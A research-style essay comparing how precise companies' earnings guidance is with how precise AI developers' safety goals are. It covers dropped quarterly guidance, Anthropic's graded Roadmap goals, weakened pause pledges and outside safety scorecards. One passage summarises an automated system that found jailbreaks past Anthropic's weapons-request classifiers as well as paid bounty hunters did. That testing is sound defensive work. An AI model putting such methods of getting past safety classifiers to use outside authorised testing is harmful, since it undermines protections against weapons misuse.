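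Investors' response to a vague forecast may also depend on the manager's record. According to Cheng and colleagues, Hirst, Koonce and Miller (1999) found that precision alone did not necessarily change how investors judged future earnings, but that it mattered more when the manager's past forecasts had been accurate. A manager with a poor record would then gain little from being vague, because investors would have discounted a precise figure anyway. The draft's results partly fit this. In all industries, managers were vaguer about bad news before selling their own shares, but they were vaguer about good news before buying only in industries where past accuracy made forecasts more credible.

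## Why firms stop giving quarterly guidance

A company can stop forecasting if it finds precise forecasts risky and vague ones useless. Since the early 2000s, many American companies have stopped forecasting quarterly earnings, usually while still forecasting annual earnings. Some say they want investors to look further ahead. Sceptics suspect these companies expect bad news and would rather not quantify it.

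According to Call, Melessa and Volant (2024), in *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*, the working paper by Lu and Skinner shows quarterly guidance peaking in 2001 and annual guidance in 2004. Both then declined and levelled off around 2010. (Call and Volant also worked on the 2021 survey of managers.)

Quarterly guidance continued to decline among the largest companies after 2010. FCLTGlobal (2017), a group that campaigns against the practice, reported that 36.0% of S&P 500 companies gave quarterly guidance in 2010 and 27.8% did in 2017. In a 2021 survey with the National Investor Relations Institute, a professional body, FCLTGlobal reported that 21% of companies gave it, compared with close to 50% of large companies in 2004. Annual guidance has lasted better and was almost twice as common as quarterly guidance in the 2021 survey.

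### The case against quarterly targets

In 2018 the investor Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, argued in the Wall Street Journal that short-termism was harming the economy, and called on companies to move away from quarterly guidance. The CFA Institute, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce had made similar appeals more than a decade earlier. These critics worry that managers who have published a figure for the quarter will try to meet it even if doing so harms the company later.

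Suppose Marlow has 100 million shares and has forecast earnings of 25 cents a share for the quarter, but three weeks before the quarter ends it is heading for 23 cents. If we ignore tax, its managers could close the gap by postponing $2 million of maintenance at one of the mills. They would meet the forecast, but the neglected machines might cost far more to repair next year.

In the survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, managers said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance, or delay new projects, to meet an earnings benchmark. Call, Melessa and Volant also cite a 2009 study by Bhojraj and colleagues, which found that companies that cut such spending to meet a quarterly benchmark had lower long-term share returns.

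A company that stops giving guidance is still measured against a consensus forecast every three months, because analysts publish quarterly estimates either way. It also gives up its main means of lowering that consensus. Stopping could therefore leave the pressure on managers unchanged or even increase it.

The SEC's proposal to let companies report every six months would not change the rules on guidance, so a company that chose to do so could still forecast a single quarter. But if it published only half-yearly figures, investors could not check a forecast for January to March, because a strong second quarter might offset a weak first one in the combined figures. Quarterly guidance would be much harder to falsify, and companies might see less reason to give it.

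### Weak results before companies stop

Houston, Lev and Tucker (2010), in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, concluded that poor operating performance is the major reason companies stop giving quarterly guidance. In their 2008 draft, they compared 222 companies that stopped between early 2002 and early 2005 with 676 that continued. A company counted as having stopped if it gave guidance in at least three of four consecutive quarters and then none in the next four. In the First Call database, 353 companies appeared to have stopped, but the researchers searched news reports and found that 94 of these had continued to give guidance that the database had missed.

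Before companies stopped giving quarterly guidance, they had falling earnings, weak share prices and a poor record of meeting the analysts' consensus. That record worsened as the first quarter without guidance approached, while companies that continued giving guidance showed no such pattern. Earnings also tended to fall in the year after a company stopped, which suggests that managers expected the decline. This inference uses later earnings to measure what managers expected, so it assumes that they had rather good foresight.

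Companies were more likely to stop giving quarterly guidance when their results were poor, when few companies in their industry gave it, when analysts disagreed widely about their earnings, and after a change of chief executive or chief financial officer.

Only 26 of the 222 firms that stopped giving quarterly guidance announced the decision. Twelve of those said that earnings had become hard to predict, ten mentioned the long term, and none gave poor results as a reason.

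Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006), in *Is Silence Golden?*, studied only companies that announced they were ending quarterly guidance. They found 96 between October 2000 and January 2006. Of these, 24 switched to annual guidance and the rest stopped giving guidance altogether. The best known was Coca-Cola, which said in December 2002 that short-term guidance got in the way of a more meaningful focus on its strategy. AT&T and McDonald's soon made similar announcements, and at least 13 companies said they were only following others.

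The shares of these 96 companies had done badly over the previous year. Public pension funds and large shareholders, who tend to invest for longer, did not own a noticeably larger share of them than of companies that kept giving guidance. In the draft, Chen and colleagues took this as evidence against the companies' stated focus on the long term.

The 2011 published version gives a more favorable account of the companies. It also covers companies that stopped quietly, and it confirms that those that stopped had performed worse than those that continued. But it gives two separate reasons a company might announce that it is stopping. Some do not expect to have good news to report, and others have long-term investors and so less need to give guidance. Coca-Cola's explanation may therefore be true of some companies, while others may use it to avoid saying that they expect no good news.

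### What managers say about stopping

Managers explain the decision differently from the researchers. In the 2021 survey, 70% said that expecting poor performance was not at all likely to make them stop giving guidance. Managers ranked uncertainty as the top reason for stopping.

These survey answers may be unreliable, because most of the managers worked at companies that still gave guidance and were guessing what would make them stop. Few people would also tell a researcher that they planned to stop guidance to hide bad news.

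Still, the two explanations are hard to separate, because bad years are usually also hard to predict. Houston and colleagues measured both how far earnings fell after a company stopped giving guidance and how far they moved, in either direction, from their earlier level. The two measures had a correlation of −0.93, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers included both in the same test. The researchers therefore cannot tell from their data whether managers stopped because they foresaw a bad year or because they could not predict how the year would go.

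This problem affects only the forward-looking evidence. Earnings had already fallen, and the companies had already missed the consensus, before they stopped giving guidance. Managers who say they stopped because of uncertainty may be sincere, but managers seem to act on uncertainty mostly when results have been poor.

### Investment and disclosure afterwards

If quarterly guidance makes managers neglect the future, companies should invest more after they stop giving it, but Houston and colleagues found that total investment did not rise. They compared spending on equipment and research in the four quarters before a company stopped with spending in the eight quarters from then on. They subtracted the industry's normal level and used companies that kept giving guidance as a control group.

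Research spending rose slightly among companies that did research, by about 0.14% of total assets a quarter. The rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a method less sensitive to extreme values, or when they measured spending against the industry median. Companies that had announced they were stopping guidance, often citing the long term, did not increase their research spending.

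This test may be a little unfair to the critics of guidance, because the companies that stopped were mostly in trouble, and a company in trouble has less to invest whatever its managers think about the long term. Houston and colleagues controlled for profits, debt and cash flow, which helps but probably does not remove the problem.

Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang (2005), however, found that companies giving regular quarterly guidance spent less on research than those giving it occasionally or never. Houston and colleagues object that the two groups may differ in many other ways, such as management style or the kind of shareholders they attract. In Quinto's reweighted sample, the companies with guidance appeared to cut research less. Together, the studies give little reason to think that a company will invest more if it stops giving quarterly guidance.

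The critics have a better case about investors. The dissertation *Does earnings guidance contribute to investor short-termism?* found that investors put more weight on short-term earnings, and less on long-term earnings, when a company gave quarterly guidance. Call, Melessa and Volant cite a 2017 study by Kim, Su and Zhu, which found less short-termism among investors after companies stopped giving quarterly guidance. Long-term institutions held more of the companies' shares, and investors put more weight on long-term earnings.

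This is consistent with the evidence on investment, because a company can attract more patient shareholders without changing what it spends. A company may also stop giving guidance because its shareholders were already becoming more patient.

Opponents of quarterly guidance also expected companies to replace it with better information about strategy and the drivers of earnings. Houston and colleagues tested this by hand-counting the forward-looking statements, other than earnings and sales forecasts, in 97 companies' press releases, quarterly filings and conference calls. They compared one quarter before each company stopped giving quarterly guidance with the same quarter afterwards. After stopping, 46 companies made fewer such statements, 30 made more and 21 made the same number. Only three started giving annual guidance, while 12 dropped their annual guidance too.

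Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their draft, which reports that earnings press releases contained more information after a company stopped giving guidance. The results probably differ because Houston and colleagues counted distinct statements, while Chen and colleagues, by Houston and colleagues' account, counted words. A company can write a longer press release without committing itself to anything more. The samples also differ, and a company that announces its decision to stop may feel obliged to offer other information instead.

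Whatever companies offered instead of quarterly guidance did not fully replace it for analysts. Both research teams found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate and more spread out. Houston and colleagues also found that companies that stopped without announcing it lost about 0.6 analysts on average, while those that announced it had no significant loss of coverage.

By October 2006, 68 of the 222 companies had resumed quarterly guidance, typically after six quarters without it. There is some evidence that they had performed better in the meantime than those that hadn't resumed, which again fits the view that companies stop giving guidance when results are poor.

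### Why stopping can lower the share price

In the 2006 draft by Chen and colleagues, share prices fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around a company's announcement that it would stop giving quarterly guidance. That would be 96 cents on Marlow's $20 share. The published version also reports a negative return.

Some of that fall may not have been a penalty for stopping. Some companies made the announcement in the same press release as their quarterly results, and the results alone could have moved the price. The fall was also larger at companies that later performed worse. Investors seem to have treated the announcement as a sign of bad news and to have been right fairly often.

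Investors have reason to be suspicious when a company with a long record of guidance stops giving it. Managers can sometimes stay vague or silent because investors cannot tell whether the managers know anything. A company that has forecast its earnings every quarter for years has shown that it can, so it has largely lost that excuse. Einhorn and Ziv (2008), whose model Call, Melessa and Volant draw on, describe past disclosure as an implicit commitment to keep disclosing. When Apple stopped giving iPhone unit figures in 2018, its shares fell 7%, and one analyst said that "an abrupt loss of disclosure suggests weakness beyond one quarter".

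Investors may even pay too much for the shares of companies that give no guidance. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* confirms that these companies report worse earnings than companies that give guidance, and argues that prices do not fully reflect this until the results come out.

When investors penalize companies for stopping guidance because they suspect bad news, they also penalize companies with nothing to hide. Suppose that 200 companies out of 1,000 expect a bad year. In normal times, 20 of these 200 stop giving guidance, and so do 8 of the other 800, because they find it a waste of time. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, but 20 of the 28 companies that stopped have bad news. That is a 71% chance, compared with 20% for a company picked at random, so the share price of any company that stops will fall. To avoid this, most of the 800 may keep giving guidance they would rather drop.

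According to Houston and colleagues, the US Chamber of Commerce in 2007 urged a large group of respected companies with good records to stop giving quarterly guidance, so that stopping would no longer look like a sign of failure. Coca-Cola's earlier announcement that it would stop had a little of that effect, and the number of companies stopping jumped in the first half of 2003. But companies did not stop on the scale the Chamber wanted until 2020.

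### A temporary way out in 2020

Between 16 March and 31 May 2020, 851 American companies announced they were withdrawing guidance, according to a count cited in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021). The post summarises research published as *Is silence golden sometimes?* (Hope, Li and colleagues, 2022), which compares 272 companies that withdrew guidance in March 2020 with companies that kept their recent guidance in place.

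The researchers measured how hard the pandemic had hit each company by how often COVID-related words appeared in its conference calls. The more exposed companies were more likely to withdraw their forecasts, as were companies whose share prices had become more volatile. Expected future performance made no significant difference, whereas Houston and colleagues found that it did for companies that stopped in ordinary years. Aaron (2021), in *Withdrawal of management earnings guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found that companies more affected by the pandemic were more likely to withdraw their guidance.

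The link between exposure and withdrawing guidance was stronger at companies with a higher risk of being sued. Two equally unsure managers could therefore make different choices because one had more to lose from missing a target.

Investors did not punish firms for withdrawing guidance. Trading volume rose, so people had noticed, but Hope and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices. On its own this would be weak evidence, because a modest fall would have been hard to detect amid that March's wild price swings. But analysts did not cut their earnings forecasts after the withdrawals either, although they disagreed more.

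A manager who has wanted to stop giving guidance for years can do so without drawing attention when many other companies are stopping too. Suppose that in the spring of 2020, 200 of 1,000 companies have bad news of their own, and 120 of them suspend guidance, as do 456 of the other 800. An investor who sees a company suspend guidance should then put the chance that it has bad news of its own at 120 in 576, or 21%, barely above the 20% for a company picked at random.

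### The companies that did not resume

Call, Melessa and Volant used the widespread halt in guidance in 2020 as a natural experiment. If some companies had kept giving guidance only because they feared their share price would fall if they stopped, those companies should have stopped along with the others in 2020 and not resumed after the uncertainty passed.

The sample was 312 companies that had forecast quarterly earnings in at least five of the eight quarters of 2018 and 2019, excluding those that had left the stock market or already stopped forecasting. Of these, 132 continued through the pandemic and 180 suspended guidance, meaning they gave no quarterly earnings forecast in the second or third quarter of 2020. By the end of 2021, when general measures of economic uncertainty had largely fallen back, 110 of the 180 had resumed and 70 had not. Bath & Body Works, for example, resumed in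 early 2021, while Abbott Laboratories had given no quarterly forecast by the end of that year.

Seventy companies stopped giving quarterly guidance, more than three times the usual number in the previous decade. Some would have stopped anyway, and some may have resumed after 2021, since many of the companies that Houston and colleagues studied resumed after a long gap. Even so, the increase is hard to explain if every company had been giving guidance because it wanted to.

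The 70 companies do not appear to have been simply the ones the pandemic hurt most. Call, Melessa and Volant found no significant difference between the two groups in how much their managers had discussed COVID, how risky they made it sound or how gloomy they were about it. The result also held when they used later measures of exposure.

Before the pandemic, companies that later stopped giving guidance had benefited less from it than companies that later resumed. They had met or beaten the analysts' consensus less often. The study's correlations imply rates of about 79% of quarters for them and 87% for the companies that resumed. The difference is little more than half a quarter in eight, but it was statistically significant after controlling for size, profitability and other factors. Analysts had also adjusted their forecasts much less in response to guidance from the companies that later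 stopped. Guidance that analysts ignore cannot lower their expectations, so these companies lost little by dropping it.

Companies that stopped had also seen heavier trading around their earnings announcements, which Call, Melessa and Volant interpret as a sign that investors were fixated on quarterly results. After the companies stopped, this trading fell relative to other companies, which the researchers see as a benefit. A simpler explanation is that the announcements contained less news, because companies usually publish guidance for the next quarter together with the results for the last one. Investors would then trade less on the announcements even if they were just as short-sighted as before.

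The table compares the share returns the study found for companies that stopped giving guidance in 2020 with those for companies that stopped between 2010 and 2019. Returns are relative to the overall market and start in the month of the first earnings announcement without guidance (month 0).

| Return to the end of | Stopped in 2020, mean | Stopped in 2020, median | Stopped 2010–2019, mean | Stopped 2010–2019, median |
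|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 3.9% | 1.3% | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| Month 3 | 10.4% | 5.1% | −0.9% | −4.1% |
| Month 6 | 15.9% | 9.5% | −2.2% | −6.4% |

Companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance in ordinary years later did slightly worse than the market, as one would expect if many of them were hiding bad news. Companies that stopped in 2020 did much better than the market. Call, Melessa and Volant conclude that these were strong companies that had wanted to stop earlier but feared investors would mistake them for weak ones.

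The returns probably overstate how strong these companies were. Markets rebounded sharply after the spring of 2020, and the shares of companies that had suspended guidance may have had more ground to recover. The comparison group stopped giving guidance in calmer years. A fairer comparison would be with the 110 companies that suspended guidance at the same time and later resumed, but the study does not report their returns. The means are also well above the medians, so a few companies with very high returns account for part of the gap. "Strong performers" describes the companies' share prices better than their profits, since the study's tests found that less profitable companies were less likely to resume guidance, as were faster-growing ones.

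Of the 312 companies that regularly gave quarterly guidance, 242 (about three quarters) either continued through the pandemic or resumed later, even though they could have stayed silent with little penalty. Fear of a falling share price therefore does not seem to have been their only reason for continuing to give guidance.

### Whether missed forecasts make companies stop

Among the 180 companies, Call, Melessa and Volant did not find that those that had missed their own forecasts more often were more likely to stop giving guidance. They had expected this pattern, which should appear if companies stop to avoid falsifiable targets. They counted how often earnings had reached at least the top of the company's latest range, or the single figure if it gave one. Their correlations imply that this happened in about 68% of quarters for the companies that stopped and 70% for those that resumed. They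 also found no significant difference when they counted quarters in which earnings reached at least the bottom of the range, or only those in which earnings fell within it.

Houston and colleagues studied companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance between 2002 and 2005. A company's record of meeting analysts' consensus forecasts helped predict whether it would stop, but its record of meeting its own forecasts did not.

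Feng and Koch (2010), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, found that managers were less likely to give quarterly guidance in a given year if their past forecasts had been too optimistic or had failed to influence analysts.

Differences in the samples may explain some of the disagreement. Feng and Koch studied whether managers gave guidance in a given year, whereas the other two studies looked only at companies that gave it regularly. Those two samples may leave out managers who had such a bad experience with guidance that they never gave it regularly. The measures also matter, because both studies of companies that stopped used the latest forecast before the results, which misses most of the embarrassment of having been wrong at the start of the quarter.

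The evidence is mixed on whether the risk of lawsuits discourages companies from giving guidance. Houston and colleagues found that companies with a higher risk of being sued were more likely to stop giving it, and one financial executive told Chen and colleagues that class-action lawyers find it easier to sue a company that misses its guidance. But among the companies that suspended guidance in 2020, those with a higher risk of being sued were more likely to resume. Call, Melessa and Volant suggest that such companies use guidance to prepare investors for bad news, since unexpectedly poor results can also lead to a lawsuit.

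Analysts' consensus forecast, by contrast, matters in both studies of companies that stopped giving guidance. Companies seem to stop more because quarterly guidance no longer helps them beat the consensus than because outsiders keep proving the companies' forecasts wrong.

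## How precise AI companies' safety goals are

Outsiders can tell when a company misses its earnings guidance because the guidance specifies a measure, a date and a bound, and the company later has to publish the result. Many people suspect that AI companies prefer safety goals without these features so that nobody can show they have failed. For example, "We will publish a risk report by July" is easy to check, but "We will keep risks acceptable" has no date and lets the company decide what is acceptable.

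The table below sorts some actual statements in this way. Anthropic's statements come from its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the list of goals that accompanies it. Those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft come from their own frameworks, as quoted or summarised in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Some of those four companies have since revised their frameworks.

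| Statement | Measure | Date | Bound | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a risk report every three to six months | Publication | Yes | Yes | Anyone can look |
| Anthropic: find ways around its own filters at least as well as paid outsiders do | Comparison of findings | 1 January 2027 | Yes | None; Anthropic judges |
| Anthropic: delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that risk is contained | Strength of an argument | None | None | None; Anthropic judges |
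| OpenAI: publish the factors behind its decisions on "major deployments" | Publication | At each major release | "Major" | Anyone can look |
| OpenAI: have outsiders test safeguards if it deems this necessary and good testing is available | Outside test | None | None | Only if OpenAI asks |
| Google DeepMind: update protections "if deemed necessary" after release | None | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind: aim to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a "material risk" | Notification | None | "Material" | Governments, once told |
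| Meta: hold periodic exercises to identify new threats | Exercises held | No fixed interval | None | None |
| Meta: update its framework in light of how released models behave | Revised framework | None | None | Anyone can read revisions |
| Microsoft: re-evaluate models at least every six months | Evaluations done | Yes | Yes | Only if Microsoft publishes them |

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check, and the hardest are promises about how safe the models will be or what the company will do if they are not safe enough. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and that Google DeepMind relied on such phrases more than Meta did. OpenAI does better on outside checks than its two rows show, because it also commits to third-party audits of its security controls.

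Outsiders have caught AI companies breaking promises that were specific enough to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not done so, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. They also report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests, although it had committed to share evaluation results.

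xAI also provides the clearest example of a company dropping a falsifiable target. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove why xAI removed them.

### From fixed rules to public goals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained several precise rules. For example, the company had to evaluate its models every three months and leave a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

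A year later, Anthropic (2026) listed its shortfalls on its policy-updates page. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said the extra days had improved the evaluations. It then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

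The rules were precise enough to expose even a three-day miss. But outsiders learned of the miss only because Anthropic reported it, and Anthropic responded by loosening the rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the earlier policy. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must also publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its progress on them openly. It can change a goal at any time, but says it will "strive to avoid" weakening one simply because it cannot meet it.

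Most checks on this grading are internal. All full-time employees can read the Roadmap without redactions, so they might notice an overly generous grade. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy does not assign any outsider to grade the goals.

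### The Roadmap's goals and grades

Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals it has closed or changed. The table lists the dated goals and their status as of the last logged update on 19 October 2026. A "result" goal requires something to work or meet a standard, while an "activity" goal requires only that Anthropic do the work.

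| Goal | Target date | Type | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Activity | Achieved (announced 2 April) |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Activity | Achieved (29 March) |
| List the components and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Activity | "Broadly achieved" |
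| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Result | "Broadly achieved", in full |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Activity | Achieved (announced 8 July) |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Mostly activity | Retired, partly done |
| Match outsiders at getting around its filters | 1 January 2027 | Result | Achieved (6 October 2026) |
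| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Result | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Activity | Open |
| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Activity | Open |
| Publish a proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Activity | Open |
| Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Activity | Open |

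All twelve goals have dates, unlike most statements in the first table. But nine of the goals mainly require Anthropic to carry out activities, and it could complete all nine without showing that its models had become any safer.

The two goals that Anthropic declared achieved in April 2026 were modest. It had set them less than six weeks before they were due and had said it was highly confident of meeting them. Outsiders cannot read the data report, so they have to take Anthropic's word that it is as thorough as promised. Anthropic had also promised that within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either set a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, saying a separate project was already under way. A company can break such a promise only by staying silent, and the goal on the pace of AI development has the same loophole.

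Anthropic's goal of getting around its own filters is much more informative. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. It pays outsiders through a "bug bounty" to find ways past these filters, called jailbreaks. The goal was to build an internal method that matched or beat all the bounty participants together, and Anthropic was only moderately confident it would succeed.

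It tested an automated system on eight bounty questions against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

Anthropic could have missed this goal, and it published numbers with its grade. The evidence still has gaps because the comparison covered only biological weapons, while the goal also covered chemical ones. Anthropic also ran the test and judged the outcome itself.

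The grades for the security projects are more generous. Ten days before the original deadline for the secure research environment, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months, saying it wanted to put the resources into other security work. In October it said it had broadly achieved "the substantive components" of the goal, but had not focused on the physical security controls included in the project description. Readers can compare this result with the original goal only because Anthropic kept the earlier wording, just as investors need a company's first forecast to judge how well it predicted its results.

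Claude's Constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic's goal was to keep it up to date, check training data against it and test whether the models followed it. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date. It had kept the document current and assessed its models, but had stopped routinely running the new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also promised to "thoroughly red-team" (try to find flaws in) its arguments that its models were aligned, and admitted that it had done so less than it intended.

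A reader could fairly call this a partial miss. Anthropic did not, and it could dispute that description because "thoroughly" has no specific threshold. In July it had also changed a more precise part of the goal, the 90-day deadline for publishing a new Constitution. The 90 days originally started when Anthropic updated the Constitution internally, but now they start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it makes the deadline later.

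Anthropic also published how confident it was of meeting four of the seven goals it has since closed, which companies rarely do with earnings ranges. The admitted shortfall in red-teaming seems to belong to a part of the Constitution goal in which it had high confidence. Four goals are too few to judge its calibration. It declared six of the seven closed goals achieved and none missed, which could reflect good work, easy goals or lenient grading.

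### Pledges to pause

The Roadmap made some of Anthropic's goals easier to check, but the policy rewrite that introduced it also made the company's most important promise harder to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". That promise was firm but imprecise, because Anthropic decided which risks were acceptable.

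Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

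Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders will usually know even less, so they would struggle to show that the company had broken the pledge. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is not a commitment anyone could check.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but credits it for announcing the change in advance. In a companion post, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The objection is fair, but Anthropic already judged what counted as "acceptable levels" under the old policy. The bigger loss is that the new promise is less firm, since the old one did not depend on what competitors did.

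The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach their red lines. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these pauses would begin only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms, so no company can break such a pledge until its competitors agree to stop. The proposals also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

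### Capability targets and the superalignment pledge

If companies are vague only about safety, their goals for what AI will be able to do should be more precise. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but outsiders can't tell whether it has missed this target without a definition of "automated AI researcher". When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the target in October 2025, he warned that the company might fail completely, so the target, like Anthropic's Roadmap, is not a hard commitment.

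The main difference is that OpenAI's target describes something the technology should be able to do, while most of the Roadmap's goals describe work for Anthropic's staff. Outsiders can also test the abilities of a released model, but they need a company's cooperation to examine its security or training data.

Anthropic defines a similar capability more exactly. Its policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which is reached if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Double speed means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic offers no comparable arithmetic for what would make a safety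 argument "strong".

Even so, Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and July 2026 and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The definition also counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects.

That allowance soon mattered. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the SEC it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in a document accompanying its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But an outsider cannot check an expectation against a published result, even if the threshold is defined exactly.

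The announcement also matters for the Roadmap, in which Anthropic says it expects to have accomplished "most of" its goals by the time AI can automate research on this scale. As of the October update, it had closed the filter and security-project goals and retired the alignment goal, while the monitoring and attack-investigation goals were still open. Anthropic could argue that this counts as most of them, or that AI has not yet reached that point because its determination was about future models.

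Since October the Roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment except the 90-day rule for updating the Constitution. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals would be most effective. The section "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes an end state without a deadline.

Few safety goals have had as clear a date and numerical bound as one OpenAI set in July 2023. It created a "superalignment" team to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

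In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised 20%. Outsiders had no published figures to check this against, so the evidence came from people who had been inside the company. The four-year deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI broke up the team more than three years before anyone could formally say it had missed its goal.

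### What the outside scores measure

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and marked down wording that left companies discretion. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%.

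The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A to F. The experts used 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, total | Stelling and colleagues, risk analysis | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
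|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− | D+ |

The risk-analysis column comes closest to measuring precision, because it covers whether a company says how much risk it will accept and which measurable signs would trigger action. Anthropic scores lower than OpenAI and Meta in that column. Its high total comes largely from governance, where it scored 49% for arrangements such as a dedicated responsible officer and protection for staff who report problems. These arrangements may make a company more trustworthy without making it easier to show that the company missed its goals.

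All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic adopt quantitative thresholds and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

Neither assessment can show how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues scored only the promises in the frameworks, so a company that promises a lot and does little can outscore a careful company that writes little down. They also checked whether a framework includes a process without judging how good the process is. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' practices as well as their promises, but it relied mainly on public information and could not verify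 the companies' claims.

Both assessments also leave out most of the Roadmap's record. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the Roadmap existed. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, by which time Anthropic had graded only the two easy goals from April.

### How far the claim holds

The claim that AI companies avoid falsifiable safety goals is too broad. Anthropic has published a dozen dated goals and kept their old wording public, so anyone can compare it with the grades. At least one goal set a standard that Anthropic's system might not have met. Microsoft committed to a fixed testing interval, and OpenAI's superalignment pledge was more precise about the resources the company would commit than most earnings guidance is about earnings.

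The claim holds much better for goals about outcomes. None of the statements examined here from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta commits the company to keeping a risk below a stated number. The claim also holds for pledges to pause, which all four have weakened. It fits Google DeepMind and Meta best, though the evidence on their wording is second-hand and partly out of date.

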